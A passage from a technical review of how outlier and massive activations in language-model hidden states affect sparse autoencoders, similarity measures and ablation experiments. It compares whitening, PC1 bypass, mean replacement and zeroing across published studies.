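Whitening also requires a well-estimated covariance matrix. The whitener for Gemma-2-2B was computed from 32,768 activations with 2,304 coordinates each. If all true variances were equal, estimates from this many independent samples would range from about 0.54 to 1.60 times the true value. That is accurate enough to flatten a spectrum that spans orders of magnitude. The real estimates are less accurate because tokens from the same text are not independent.

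### How whitening compares with bypass

Delisle and Tan found that on Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening cut content error by 39.4% and PC1 bypass cut it by 37.6%. On GPT-2, each method cut content error by about 1.6%.

On Qwen, whitening raised total error to 2.4 times the standard value, while bypass lowered it. From the published figures, about three quarters of the whitened SAE's total error must lie along PC1. This is consistent with how whitening weights errors. It divides an error along PC1 by PC1's enormous variance, so training puts little pressure on the SAE to reconstruct PC1 precisely. The model's loss was nevertheless 2.465 nats with either the whitened or the bypass SAE, compared with 2.505 with the standard one. Ranking the SAEs by total FVU would therefore put the whitened SAE last, even though the model performs better with it than with the standard SAE.

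Sarawatula and Klindt undo the whitening before computing the reconstruction error, so their loss still weights directions by raw variance. Only the encoder's input and the sparsity penalty use the whitened space. But Delisle and Tan describe undoing the transformation only for the evaluation, so their SAEs presumably minimized the error in the whitened space.

Their whitening is also partial. To avoid amplifying noise, they add a constant ε, equal to one ten-thousandth of PC1's variance, to each component's variance before taking the square root. In Qwen, ε is about 9% of the total variance outside PC1. Any component with variance below ε ends up with a variance of less than 0.5 instead of 1, and most end up far below that. The procedure therefore shrinks PC1 drastically and leaves much of the rest in nearly its original proportions. This resembles a soft version of bypass, which may explain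 why the two give almost the same content error. In GPT-2, ε is only about 0.3% of the content variance, so the whitening is more complete. Whitening also raised GPT-2's loss slightly, from 4.114 to 4.136 nats.

Whitening's gain in sparse probing seems to come from equalizing the ordinary directions rather than from removing the dominant one. When Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on single features, bypass changed accuracy from 55.6% to 55.5% in Pythia-160M and from 59.2% to 58.5% in Gemma-2-2B, the two models in which whitening had helped. The tasks and training settings differed between the whitening and bypass experiments, so this evidence is only suggestive. With 20 features, the average difference between standard and bypass SAEs was below one percentage point in every model.

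### How PC1 bypass works

PC1 bypass takes the dominant direction out of the SAE's job altogether:

1. Compute the mean μ and the PC1 direction v₁ from training activations. Delisle and Tan used 50,000 activations to find v₁.
2. Subtract the PC1 component from each centered activation and train the SAE on what remains: x′ = (x − μ) − [v₁ · (x − μ)] v₁
3. Add the mean and the original PC1 component back to the SAE's output: x̂ = μ + SAE(x′) + [v₁ · (x − μ)] v₁

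The language model still receives the PC1 component unchanged. The SAE no longer needs features to represent it, and errors outside PC1 have the same weights as on raw activations.

The table compares standard SAEs, bypass SAEs, and a repair that takes less compute, which keeps the standard SAE but excludes features aligned with PC1 from the importance ranking. The first three columns of numbers give the percentage of the 50 most important features that reappear in other training runs. The last column gives the reduction in the extra next-token loss caused by replacing the model's hidden state with the SAE's output.

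| Model | Standard | PC1-aligned features excluded | Bypass | Fall in content error | Fall in extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6 | 95 | 99.5 | 33.9% | 43.8% |
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73 | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6 | 90 | 92 | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4 | 96 | 95.5 | 1.9% | 10.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 13 | 87 | 83 | 1.4% | 7.8% |
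| Pythia-70M | 47.5 | 81.5 | 81 | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87 | 96 | 93.5 | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92 | 92 | 94.5 | 0.8% | 2.8% |

(Qwen's fall in content error is 33.9% here and 37.6% in the preprocessing comparison because the two experiments used different test data and feature budgets.)

Bypass makes the top of the ranking reproducible in every affected model, but it improves reconstruction only slightly outside Qwen. Some of the improvement comes from the additional PC1 coefficient. When Delisle and Tan reduced the budget to 63 features plus PC1, Qwen kept 99% of the gain in content error, while GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B kept between 68% and 80%. The lower loss in GPT-2 is also not robust, since it did not appear in the preprocessing comparison.

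In Pythia-160M, removing PC1 alone was enough to raise the share of top features that recurred from 4% to 86%, and the share stayed between 74% and 90% with up to 50 components removed. In Pythia-1.4B, bypass raised the share to 68% at layer 3 and 92% at layer 12, but lowered it slightly at the last layer, where PC1 does not dominate. Researchers should therefore check PC1's share at the chosen layer before using bypass. If the first position causes PC1's dominance and the training data exclude that position, PC1 is an ordinary direction and bypass would only withhold content from the SAE.

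Whole dictionaries generally did not become more reproducible, except in Qwen, where the share of all features that recur rose from 48% to 61%.

### Descriptions and steering after bypass

Delisle and Tan also ran their description test, in which a score of 0.5 is chance, on the features that bypass brings to the top. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B took turns as describer and evaluator.

| Model | Qwen describes: standard | Qwen describes: bypass | Mistral describes: standard | Mistral describes: bypass |
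|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Scores rose in the five models where the top features had been the least reproducible, and fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The drop in Llama may be due more to the test than to bypass. Llama's PC1-aligned features are active at the first position, which an evaluator can easily recognize because no text precedes it. A feature that merely marks the start of a text therefore gets a high score. When those features are removed, the ones that replace them are harder to describe but more informative.

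The gains also depended on the test examples. In a harder version of the test, some of the negative examples were passages where a feature with a similar direction was active. With Mistral writing the descriptions, scores on this version did not improve in GPT-2 or Qwen-2.5-7B (0.63 before and 0.62 after in both).

The evidence on steering comes mostly from the earlier test with "is" and "are". The researchers copied the values of five features from a sentence with a plural subject to one with a singular subject, or the reverse, and counted a success when the model switched verbs. As a control, copying the same features from a sentence in which only another noun had changed had to leave the verb unchanged. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, where features from the standard top 50 had never worked, features from bypass SAEs succeeded in 7%, 38% and 2% of cases, about as often as features from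 the standard ranking with the PC1-aligned ones excluded. Doubling the size of the edit raised the success rate for bypass features to 49% in GPT-2, 72% in Pythia-1.4B and 30% in Qwen, but the rate for standard features stayed near zero. In Gemma-2-2B, every ranking succeeded about 64% of the time.

The benefit was mostly limited to agreement. Delisle and Tan also tried to change which person a model names as the recipient of an object in sentences that mention two people. The success rate in GPT-2 was 12% with the filtered ranking and 0.4% with the standard one, and it stayed below 4% in all other models. In Pythia-6.9B, neither correction produced any successes on the agreement task, although that result comes from one training run.

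### Excluding PC1-aligned features afterwards

Retraining an existing dictionary often takes too much compute. The alternative is to drop features with a PC1 alignment of 0.01 or more from the ranking. This removed between 0.7% and 3.9% of the features in use and did about as well as bypass for reproducibility, as the table above shows.

The features that rank highest after the exclusion have much smaller effects, because deleting one of them does not disrupt the cancellation between tiles. In GPT-2, deleting one of the standard top 50 features raised the loss by 0.097 nats on average, compared with 0.013 for the top 50 after the exclusion and 0.014 for the top 50 of a bypass SAE.

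The exclusion changes only the ranking. The dictionary still uses active features to represent PC1, and its total FVU still obscures the content error. Computing the content FVU separately corrects the score but leaves the dictionary unchanged. Retraining with bypass may therefore be worthwhile in Qwen, where bypass cuts the content error by a third, but in GPT-2 or Gemma it adds little beyond the exclusion. The L1 penalty on the TopK loss, described earlier, also makes the top features reproducible, but it too requires retraining.

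### Released dictionaries

Many researchers use published SAEs instead of training their own, so the preprocessing used for those releases matters more in practice than the experiments above. Delisle and Tan ran 50 released SAEs from five collections on Wikipedia text and computed the ratio of content FVU to total FVU.

| Release | Model | Preprocessing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Leaves out special tokens | 1.02 to 1.06 |
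| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | GPT-2 | Own mean and unit norm for each token | 1.03 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | One scale factor, leaves out special tokens | 1.04 to 1.56 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B | Leaves out special tokens | 1.35 to 2.20 |
| *Qwen-Scope*, all tokens | Qwen3-8B | Training excluded extreme norms | 4.0 to 220 |
| *Qwen-Scope*, extreme tokens removed | Qwen3-8B | Same | 1.03 to 1.09 |

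The ratio depends on the activations and hardly on the quality of the dictionary. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, four SAEs with different widths and sparsity had total errors between 18% and 24%, and all four had a ratio of 1.25. Delisle and Tan measured a far higher ratio, 4.5, for their own SAEs on nearly the same layer, mainly because Gemma Scope leaves out the start marker. The highest ratio in the first Gemma release, 1.56, comes from the middle layer of the 9B model. Interpretability researchers often study middle layers, so the release's median of 1.05 understates the problem for them.

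Lieberum and colleagues use the ordinary total FVU, which gives PC1 full weight. They mask special tokens, so their token selection matches the one used for the ratios above. They treat FVU as a secondary measure and rely mainly on the rise in the model's loss, which does not weight errors by variance.

Gemma 3 has a higher ratio than Gemma 2 even though both releases skip the same kinds of tokens, which is consistent with Gemma 3 having extreme values at every token. A ratio of 2.2 implies that PC1 still held about 55% of the variance.

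For OpenAI's SAEs, the ratio is 1.03 on the normalized vectors that the SAEs receive, but 10.9 for the same dictionary once its outputs return to the original scale. Both figures are correct, but published FVU values from a normalized space can't be compared with those from a raw space.

The Qwen figures need the most care. On all tokens, the SAEs at layer 7 had a total FVU of 102% to 110%, worse than predicting the mean. Delisle and Tan then removed activations longer than 5, 10 or 20 times the median. At layers 7 and 18, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of the tokens, or close to one per 128-token passage, and the ratio fell to 1.03. At layer 30, the largest cutoff removed nothing and the ratio stayed at 4.0. These SAEs therefore work as well as the others on ordinary tokens, but a user who includes the first token of a text gets meaningless features for that token. The ratios cover only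 Qwen3-8B. *Qwen-Scope* names it as one of the two models with the most outliers, so the other five in the release may behave better.

### Crosscoders and vision models

A crosscoder is an SAE that jointly reconstructs two activation vectors, such as those from two layers or two training stages, from one set of features. Researchers use it to find which features the two share. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on four pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B, and only 3–4% of the 50 most important features recurred across runs. Removing the first principal component (PC1) from both inputs raised this to 83–93% and lowered the content error by 21–31%. Neither giving each input its own scale factor nor removing a random direction helped, so the gain came from removing PC1 specifically.

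In the image transformer DINOv2-base, by contrast, bypass lowered content FVU only from 34.3% to 33.3%, and the share of all features that recurred across runs fell from 29% to 17%. Changing the model did more to make total FVU reflect the content error. The researchers added an empty register token at inference and redirected the activity of 50 neurons into it. Total FVU rose to 41%, close to the content FVU of 43%, which nearly matched the version of the model trained with registers. When they redirected only two neurons, PC1 still held 76% of the variance and content FVU was still four times total FVU.

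## Whether the corrections throw away information the model uses

PC1 bypass passes the dominant direction through to the model unchanged, but most of the other corrections shrink or delete outliers. Deletion defeats the purpose of the analysis if the outlier is part of what the researcher wants to explain, but is otherwise harmless. Published experiments appear to conflict on whether models use these outliers. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, and the models' predictions barely changed. Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed two coordinates throughout BERT-base, and its prediction loss almost doubled.

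### Information, use and relevance

An outlier coordinate can matter in three ways. It carries information about a property if its value helps to predict that property. The model uses it if changing it changes the output. It is necessary for an analysis if leaving it out would hide something the researcher set out to explain.

The massive activation of LLaMA2-7B at the first token carries almost no information about the text. Its value is close to 2,557 in every text, and it can't depend on the words that follow, because the model reads from left to right. But the model relies on it heavily. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero in one layer, at most four numbers per text, perplexity rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. A study of why so much attention goes to the first token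 needs this value, but a comparison of how the model represents "bank" in two sentences does not.

The rogue dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel plotted often take distinctive values at full stops and at the first position, so they carry information about punctuation and position. But zeroing the dimension that dominates XLNet's last layer had almost no effect on the model's predictions.

### Comparing the ablation experiments

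Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed every coordinate, one at a time, in one of the last four layers and measured the KL divergence between the model's original and altered predictions on Wikipedia text. They used about 10,000 predictions per model and expressed each coordinate's effect as a share of the total. In the last layer of GPT-2, the three coordinates that supply 97% of the average cosine similarity had a negligible share of the effect. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Zeroing a dominant coordinate often changed predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one, but far less than its contribution to cosine similarity would suggest.

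Kovaleva and colleagues instead zeroed the outlier coordinates in every layer's output by setting the corresponding LayerNorm parameters γ and β to zero. This raised RoBERTa's loss from 1.99 to 7.85 and multilingual BERT's from 1.93 to 6.92. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates changed the loss by at most 0.04 in any of the six BERT-type models.

Puccetti and colleagues repeated the experiment on BERT-base with five fine-tuning runs and found the same pattern. Accuracy on MNLI, a language-inference benchmark, fell from 84.5% to 81.4% without dimension 308, to 73.2% without dimension 381 and to 58.4% without either.

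| Study | Model | Set to zero | Layers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timkey and van Schijndel | GPT-2, XLNet | One coordinate at a time | One of the last four | Almost none for the dominant coordinates |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | BERT-base | Two coordinates | All | Loss 2.30 to 4.53 |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | XLNet | Two coordinates | All | Loss 5.2 to 8.4 |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | GPT-2 large | One coordinate | All | Loss 3.0 to 3.2 |
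| Puccetti and colleagues | BERT-base, fine-tuned | Two coordinates | All | MNLI accuracy 84.5% to 58.4% |
| Sun, Chen and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B | Up to four values | Layer 2 | Perplexity 5.47 to infinity |
| Macocco and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 14B | 38 coordinates | Last | Next-word accuracy 49.9% to 32.2% |

The number and position of the layers explain much of the disagreement, because Kovaleva and colleagues obtained both results in the same model. Disabling BERT-base's outliers in only the first or only the last layer did little or no harm, but the harm grew steadily as they disabled them in more layers, working back from the last. Removing a value from the last layer affects only the final prediction step, while removing it earlier affects every later attention block. Puccetti and colleagues also found that the damage depended on the layer. Removing dimension 381 did the most damage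 in layers 4 to 6, and removing dimension 308 did the most in layers 10 and 11. A test of only the last four layers would therefore catch the damage from 308 but miss the worst of the damage from 381.

Removing coordinates one at a time can understate their importance if the remaining ones can compensate. In GPT-2 large, removing one coordinate raised the loss by only 0.2, but removing six together multiplied perplexity by more than 300. Timkey and van Schijndel removed GPT-2's three dominant coordinates separately, so their results may understate the coordinates' combined importance.

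The two studies' XLNet results may concern different dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel picked the coordinates that contribute most to cosine similarity. For XLNet and GPT-2, Kovaleva and colleagues disabled each coordinate in turn and reported the ones whose removal hurt performance most, so the large effect is partly a result of how they chose the coordinates.

**Method of removal.** LayerNorm applies γ and β after its division, so zeroing those two parameters for an outlier's coordinate leaves the outlier in that step's divisor, and the other coordinates keep their usual size. Zeroing the raw value in the residual stream, as Sun, Chen and colleagues did, also shrinks the divisor. In the toy example this makes the other coordinates 3.74 times as large after normalization. In LLaMA2-7B the factor exceeds 100 at the affected tokens, so the later blocks receive vectors very different from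 those they were trained on. In GPT-2, Kovaleva and colleagues only stopped the feed-forward blocks from writing to the coordinate. What the embeddings and attention blocks write there remains, which may be one reason for the mild effect.

These differences are enough to explain why the BERT results appear to conflict. They could plausibly explain the GPT-2 and XLNet results too, but neither study tested the same coordinates under both designs.

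### Zeroing against mean replacement

Setting a coordinate to zero gives it an extreme value if it is always near 2,557 rather than averaging zero. This removes the coordinate's variation, which may carry information, and also its constant level, which the later layers may rely on. Replacing the value with its mean removes only the variation.

Sun, Chen and colleagues ran both versions. They changed the massive activations only in the layer where they first appear, and measured perplexity on the WikiText corpus and average accuracy on the five benchmarks.

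| Model | Measure | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Accuracy | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Perplexity | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Accuracy | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations had no effect. The models depend on the massive activations being present, but not on how their values differ between texts. The values act like the bias β in LayerNorm, a constant that the network adds regardless of the input. Subtracting this constant in an analysis therefore removes nothing that distinguishes one text from another, even though the model would fail without the constant.

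BERT may need only the constant offset in its outlier dimensions, or it may also use their variation across tokens. Kovaleva and colleagues and Puccetti and colleagues removed the scale γ and bias β together, which deletes both the variation and most of the offset. Setting only γ to zero would leave the coordinate equal to β for every token. If accuracy held up, the model would need only the constant, whereas a collapse would mean that the variation matters too.

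*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) gives some indication of how much the choice of replacement value matters in other models. It disabled the 1% of units that responded most strongly to grammatical sentences, first by setting them to zero and then by setting them to a mean. The accuracy losses from the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, 0.766 in Gemma, and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose mean activations often lie far from zero. However, the mean appears to be taken over all units and layers, so it would not equal the mean of any particular outlier. The GPT-2 result therefore shows that the replacement value matters in that model, but not which value is right.

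### Token frequency

Puccetti and colleagues linked the damage from removing outlier dimensions in BERT to how often each token occurs in the training data. In the middle layers, the magnitude of dimension 381 correlated with the encoded token's frequency far more strongly than that of a random coordinate did, and the correlation peaked in the same layers where removing the dimension did the most harm. For dimension 308, the correlation was strongest in the early layers, but removal did the most harm in the late ones.

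They also found a possible reason why removing the outliers damages the model. BERT's attention often concentrates on special tokens and punctuation, which appears as vertical stripes in a plot of which token attends to which. In an example from layer 10, the stripes vanished when they removed the outliers. Tokens with a large value in an outlier dimension also tended to receive more attention from other tokens. These dimensions may therefore matter more for directing attention than for encoding information about a token.

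To test whether frequency causes the outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three versions of a smaller BERT from the same starting point:

- One had a separator token after every sentence. Removing its most damaging outlier reduced MNLI accuracy from 79.6% to 66.9%.
- One had about a tenth as many separators. The same removal reduced accuracy from 79.2% to 47.4%.
- In the third, they replaced half of the occurrences of frequent tokens with rare ones. Its worst outlier cost only 2.4 points, from 76.8% to 74.4%.

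Flattening the frequency distribution nearly removed the effect, but the scrambled text also produced a worse model, whose performance may have had less room to fall. Frequency is also an incomplete explanation, because removing two outliers from an image transformer lowered its accuracy by 7.6 points on a 100-class task, and images have no vocabulary in the ordinary sense.

### Outliers that favor common words

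Macocco and colleagues studied only the last layer of eight larger language models released between 2022 and 2025. They gave each model 50,000 passages of 100 words and checked whether its top prediction for the next token was correct. They then set either all the outlier dimensions or all the other dimensions to zero.

| Model | Outliers | Full model | Outliers zeroed | Only outliers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
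| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
| Stable LM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. Deleting outliers from the last layer is therefore not safe in general, despite the results for BERT and GPT-2. Most of these last-layer outliers are not outliers in earlier layers, so researchers can't infer their role by studying the middle of the network.

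In five of the eight models, the outliers make common words more likely. Without the outliers, Pythia 12B predicted 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504. With only the outliers, it predicted 195 different tokens and chose "the" for about 30% of the passages. The output weights of frequent words tend to be large in the outlier coordinates, so these coordinates raise the logits of those words in every context. When Pythia 12B correctly predicts "States" instead of "the", the outliers still add about 5 to the logit of "the", but the other 5,084 coordinates outweigh them.

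So these outliers encode which words are common in the language and hardly anything about the specific passage. Because their contribution is nearly constant, replacing them with their means would probably preserve most of the accuracy, but the experiments only tested replacing them with zero.

Outliers can exist before a model relies on them. Pythia 12B already had 38 outliers after 4,000 training steps, when removing them lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Removing outliers lowered accuracy by 3.3 points after 16,000 steps and by 8.7 points at the end of training.

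Removing outliers makes BERT predict common words more often, but makes most of these models predict them less often. Macocco and colleagues point to differences in architecture and in the definition of an outlier. Differences between the interventions may also explain it. Puccetti and colleagues disabled outliers in all layers, which disrupts BERT's use of context, and a model without context would do best to guess common words. Zeroing outliers only in the last layer leaves the use of context intact and directly removes the preference for common words.

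### Attention sinks and whether models need outliers

The model seems to use massive activations in its middle layers for attention. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) tested this in Llama 3 8B by deleting the first feed-forward block's output at the start-of-text token, where the massive activation arises. No attention sinks then formed at any depth. The entropy of the hidden states, a measure of how evenly they spread over directions, stayed at about 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. The block's output at that one token thus produced both the sinks and the concentration of variance that distorts similarity scores.

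According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, a single massive activation can have a large effect because, after normalization, its token has nearly the same vector whatever the text. The model can therefore use this vector as a set of extra parameters, and attention heads can learn to direct attention to it. The resulting attention sinks let the model adjust how much each head contributes and push some heads towards nearby words.

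Changes to the architecture or training can reportedly suppress either massive activations or attention sinks without making the model worse at predicting text. A trained model can therefore depend on a feature that a model built or trained differently would not need. Zeroing the feature can't show whether other models would need it, because it only tests a model that already has it.

Vemula gave models a second residual stream. The layers compute in the first stream and can only add to the second, which the model's prediction comes from. If outliers arise because one stream must serve for both computation and prediction, the prediction stream should have none. In a model with 290 million parameters, the prediction stream still developed an outlier, with a start-token concentration of 3.36 compared with 1.01 in the ordinary model. A stronger penalty on writing to the prediction stream raised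 the concentration to 4.69.

This result supports a weaker conclusion than Vemula's claim that models need the outliers. The outlier in the answer stream was only 7.0 times the median coordinate, compared with 28.3 times in the ordinary model. Normalizing the queries and keys in attention reduced the outlier about as much, to 6.8 times, and removed its concentration at the start token, without measurably worsening perplexity. At this scale, then, it seems models can be trained to do without large outliers, though the preference for some fixed coordinate is harder to remove.

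### A classification task on one coordinate

Fine-tuning can also put information that matters to the user into an outlier. Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on five binary classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, using four random seeds. GPT-2's three most variable dimensions were the same before and after fine-tuning. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, some dimensions were outliers in every task and with every seed. Outliers were less persistent in the Pythia models.

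They then kept only the dimension with the highest variance. They assigned each sentence to one of two classes by whether its value in that dimension exceeded a threshold chosen on the training data. The table gives the average accuracy over the five tasks.

| Model | Whole model | One outlier dimension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% |
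| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2% | 65.8% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% |
| DistilBERT | 80.5% | 63.9% |

On film reviews, GPT-2 scored 91.7% using a single dimension and 91.8% using all of them. BERT did worse using only its most variable dimension, but on a question-answering task its fifth most variable dimension alone scored within 0.6% of the full model.

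Rudman and colleagues read the label from one dimension but did not remove that dimension to see whether the classifier failed. Their result shows that the dimension contains the information, but not whether the model uses it. They also found a strong correlation between a dimension's variance and how accurately it predicts the label, which may partly reflect the label itself. Fine-tuning pushes the two classes apart, and if their averages lie at +a and −a in some coordinate, that separation alone gives the coordinate a variance of a².

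At least in BERT, the label does not have to be encoded in the outlier dimensions. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both of BERT-base's outliers before fine-tuning, the model learned the tasks almost as well, scoring 0.7 to 2.9 points lower than usual. Disabling them after fine-tuning lowered scores by 8.6 to 44.1 points, because the model had come to depend on dimensions it could have learned the tasks without.

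Deleting the outlier dimension before an analysis could remove the clearest evidence of what a model like GPT-2 learned in fine-tuning, a risk that would not arise with the pretrained model.

### Predictions from signs alone

If an outlier's size mattered as much to a model's predictions as it does in a sum of squares, making all coordinates the same size should ruin those predictions. Nalagatla tested this on four language models in *Bag of Dims* (2026). For each of 200 prompts, Nalagatla replaced every entry of the last hidden state with +1 or −1, according to its sign, and multiplied the result by the output matrix as usual.

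| Model | Same top token, all signs | In top five, all signs | Same top token, 800 largest | In top five, 800 largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 56.5% | 84.0% | 68.5% | 90.0% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 49.0% | 72.0% | 53.5% | 81.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.5% | 93.0% | 73.5% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.5% | 59.5% | 51.5% | 77.0% |

Randomly shuffled signs never gave the right token. Using only the signs of the 800 largest-magnitude coordinates, out of 2,560 to 5,120, worked better than using all the signs (last two columns). Large coordinates thus contribute more to the prediction than small ones, so a correction that deletes coordinates because they are large may remove information the model uses. The 800 coordinates far outnumber the handful of outliers, though, so the result does not show what the outliers themselves contribute.

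Keeping only the signs still loses a lot of information, since the top prediction changed for 38% to 63% of the prompts. The signs preserve broad categories more reliably. Nalagatla compared them with a trained linear probe on 175 categories of words, such as animals or professions. The signs scored 0.98 and the probe 0.9997, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Reducing coordinates to their signs doesn't remove offsets either. A coordinate that is always positive counts as a match between every pair of tokens. When Nalagatla searched for similar words without labels, such coordinates dominated the comparison, so the search had to use the sign of each value relative to the coordinate's mean.

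### What each correction discards

Ablation changes the values the model computes with, while a correction for cosine similarity or CKA changes only a copy used for the analysis. Zeroing 38 coordinates lowers Qwen 2.5 14B's accuracy by almost 18 points, but leaving them out of a similarity score doesn't affect the model. The correction is still a problem if the score then omits something the researcher wanted to measure.

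| Correction | Reversible | What the analysis loses |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the mean | Yes | Nothing that distinguishes inputs |
| Standardization | Yes | Nothing, but the relative size of coordinates no longer counts |
| Whitening | Yes, if no direction has zero variance | Nothing in principle, but noise counts as much as signal |
| Zeroing coordinates | No | Everything in those coordinates |
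| Removing top components | No | Everything along those directions, including any content they share with the outlier |
| Capping values, ranks or signs | No | Some or all differences in magnitude |
| Leaving out tokens | No | Whatever happens at those tokens |
| PC1 bypass | Yes | An explanation of PC1, but not its value |

**Reversible corrections.** After subtracting the mean, standardizing or whitening, a researcher can recover the original hidden states from the stored statistics. This matters when the result has to go back into the model, as with a sparse autoencoder. It matters less for a similarity score, because a single number isn't enough to recover a hidden state. For such scores, standardizing an outlier has almost the same effect as deleting it, much as shrinking and deleting gave nearly equal accuracy in Fastowski's test on XLM-R.

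These methods reweight coordinates or directions, which can still hide information. Standardization can inflate coordinates that barely vary, and whitening can do the same to directions. Earlier sections described how this can harm classification and SAE reconstruction.

Numerical precision also limits reversibility. Macocco and colleagues ran four of their eight models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores about two to three significant digits. Near 2,600, neighbouring values in this format are 16 apart, so a stored value can be off by up to 8. That is 40 times the median activation in LLaMA2-7B. Standardization confines this error to one coordinate, but whitening mixes coordinates and can spread it to others.

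Deleting coordinates, components or magnitudes permanently removes information from that analysis, and how much this matters depends on what the outlier held. LLaMA2-7B's massive activations held a constant, so deleting them from the copy loses almost no information. In a fine-tuned GPT-2, the outlier can hold the class label. Before deleting anything, a researcher can test how well the outlier alone predicts the property under study, as Rudman and colleagues did. Capping a value at a limit is milder than deleting it, since the capped value still shows whether the outlier is high or low. But if the limit lies below most of the outlier's values, capping makes a varying coordinate nearly constant.

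Filtering out the first token or other extreme tokens preserves all the coordinates of the remaining tokens. It is the most selective option for models such as LLaMA2-13B, whose extreme values occur only at the first token. However, the results then don't cover the filtered tokens, which are the ones where attention sinks occur.

**PC1 bypass** loses no signal, but the dictionary has no feature for PC1, so it doesn't explain what the model does with that component. This gap is substantial in Qwen-2.5-7B, where removing the PC1 part of just 50 features raised the model's loss by 4.4 nats. The unexplained part is easy to isolate because it is one number per token. A researcher can plot that number against token position, punctuation or word frequency, or replace it with its mean and see whether the predictions change.

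### When to leave the outliers in

The case for keeping outliers is strongest when researchers are studying what produces the model's output. In Pythia 12B, 36 outlier coordinates contribute about as much to the logits of the most favored common words as the other 5,084 combined. A researcher who drops them and then asks why the model predicted "the" would attribute the whole prediction to the remaining coordinates. Studies of attention have the same problem, because the attention sink can't be explained without the massive activation at the first token.

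Researchers should also keep the outliers, at their original values or at their means, whenever they change a hidden state and run the rest of the model, for example by swapping in a hidden state from another text, adding a steering vector or inserting an SAE's output. Otherwise they could mistake a collapse like the one in LLaMA2 for evidence about the concept under study.

Raw cosine similarity and raw CKA don't necessarily describe what the model uses, even though they keep the outliers. A single dimension dominates cosine similarity in XLNet's last layer, yet removing it from that layer hardly affects the predictions. The raw scores weight coordinates by size, but a coordinate's importance to the model depends on what later layers do with it.

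The Jacobian J of the logits with respect to the hidden state would give a weighting closer to the model's own. A small change δ moves the logits by approximately Jδ, whose squared length is δᵀJᵀJδ. This has the same form as the weighted errors in SAE preprocessing, with M = JᵀJ, and it gives little weight to a large coordinate that has little effect on the logits.

The Jacobian can also give little weight to a coordinate that the model can't do without. In the toy example, raising the outlier from 100 to 101 changes its normalized value only from 26.71 to 26.73 and shrinks the other coordinates by less than 1%. The Jacobian describes the effect of such small changes, so it gives the outlier almost no weight, even though setting the outlier to zero makes every other coordinate 3.74 times as large. As with mean replacement and zeroing, the two measures serve different purposes. The Jacobian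 is the better guide to which differences between inputs affect the output, while removal shows which constants the computation depends on.
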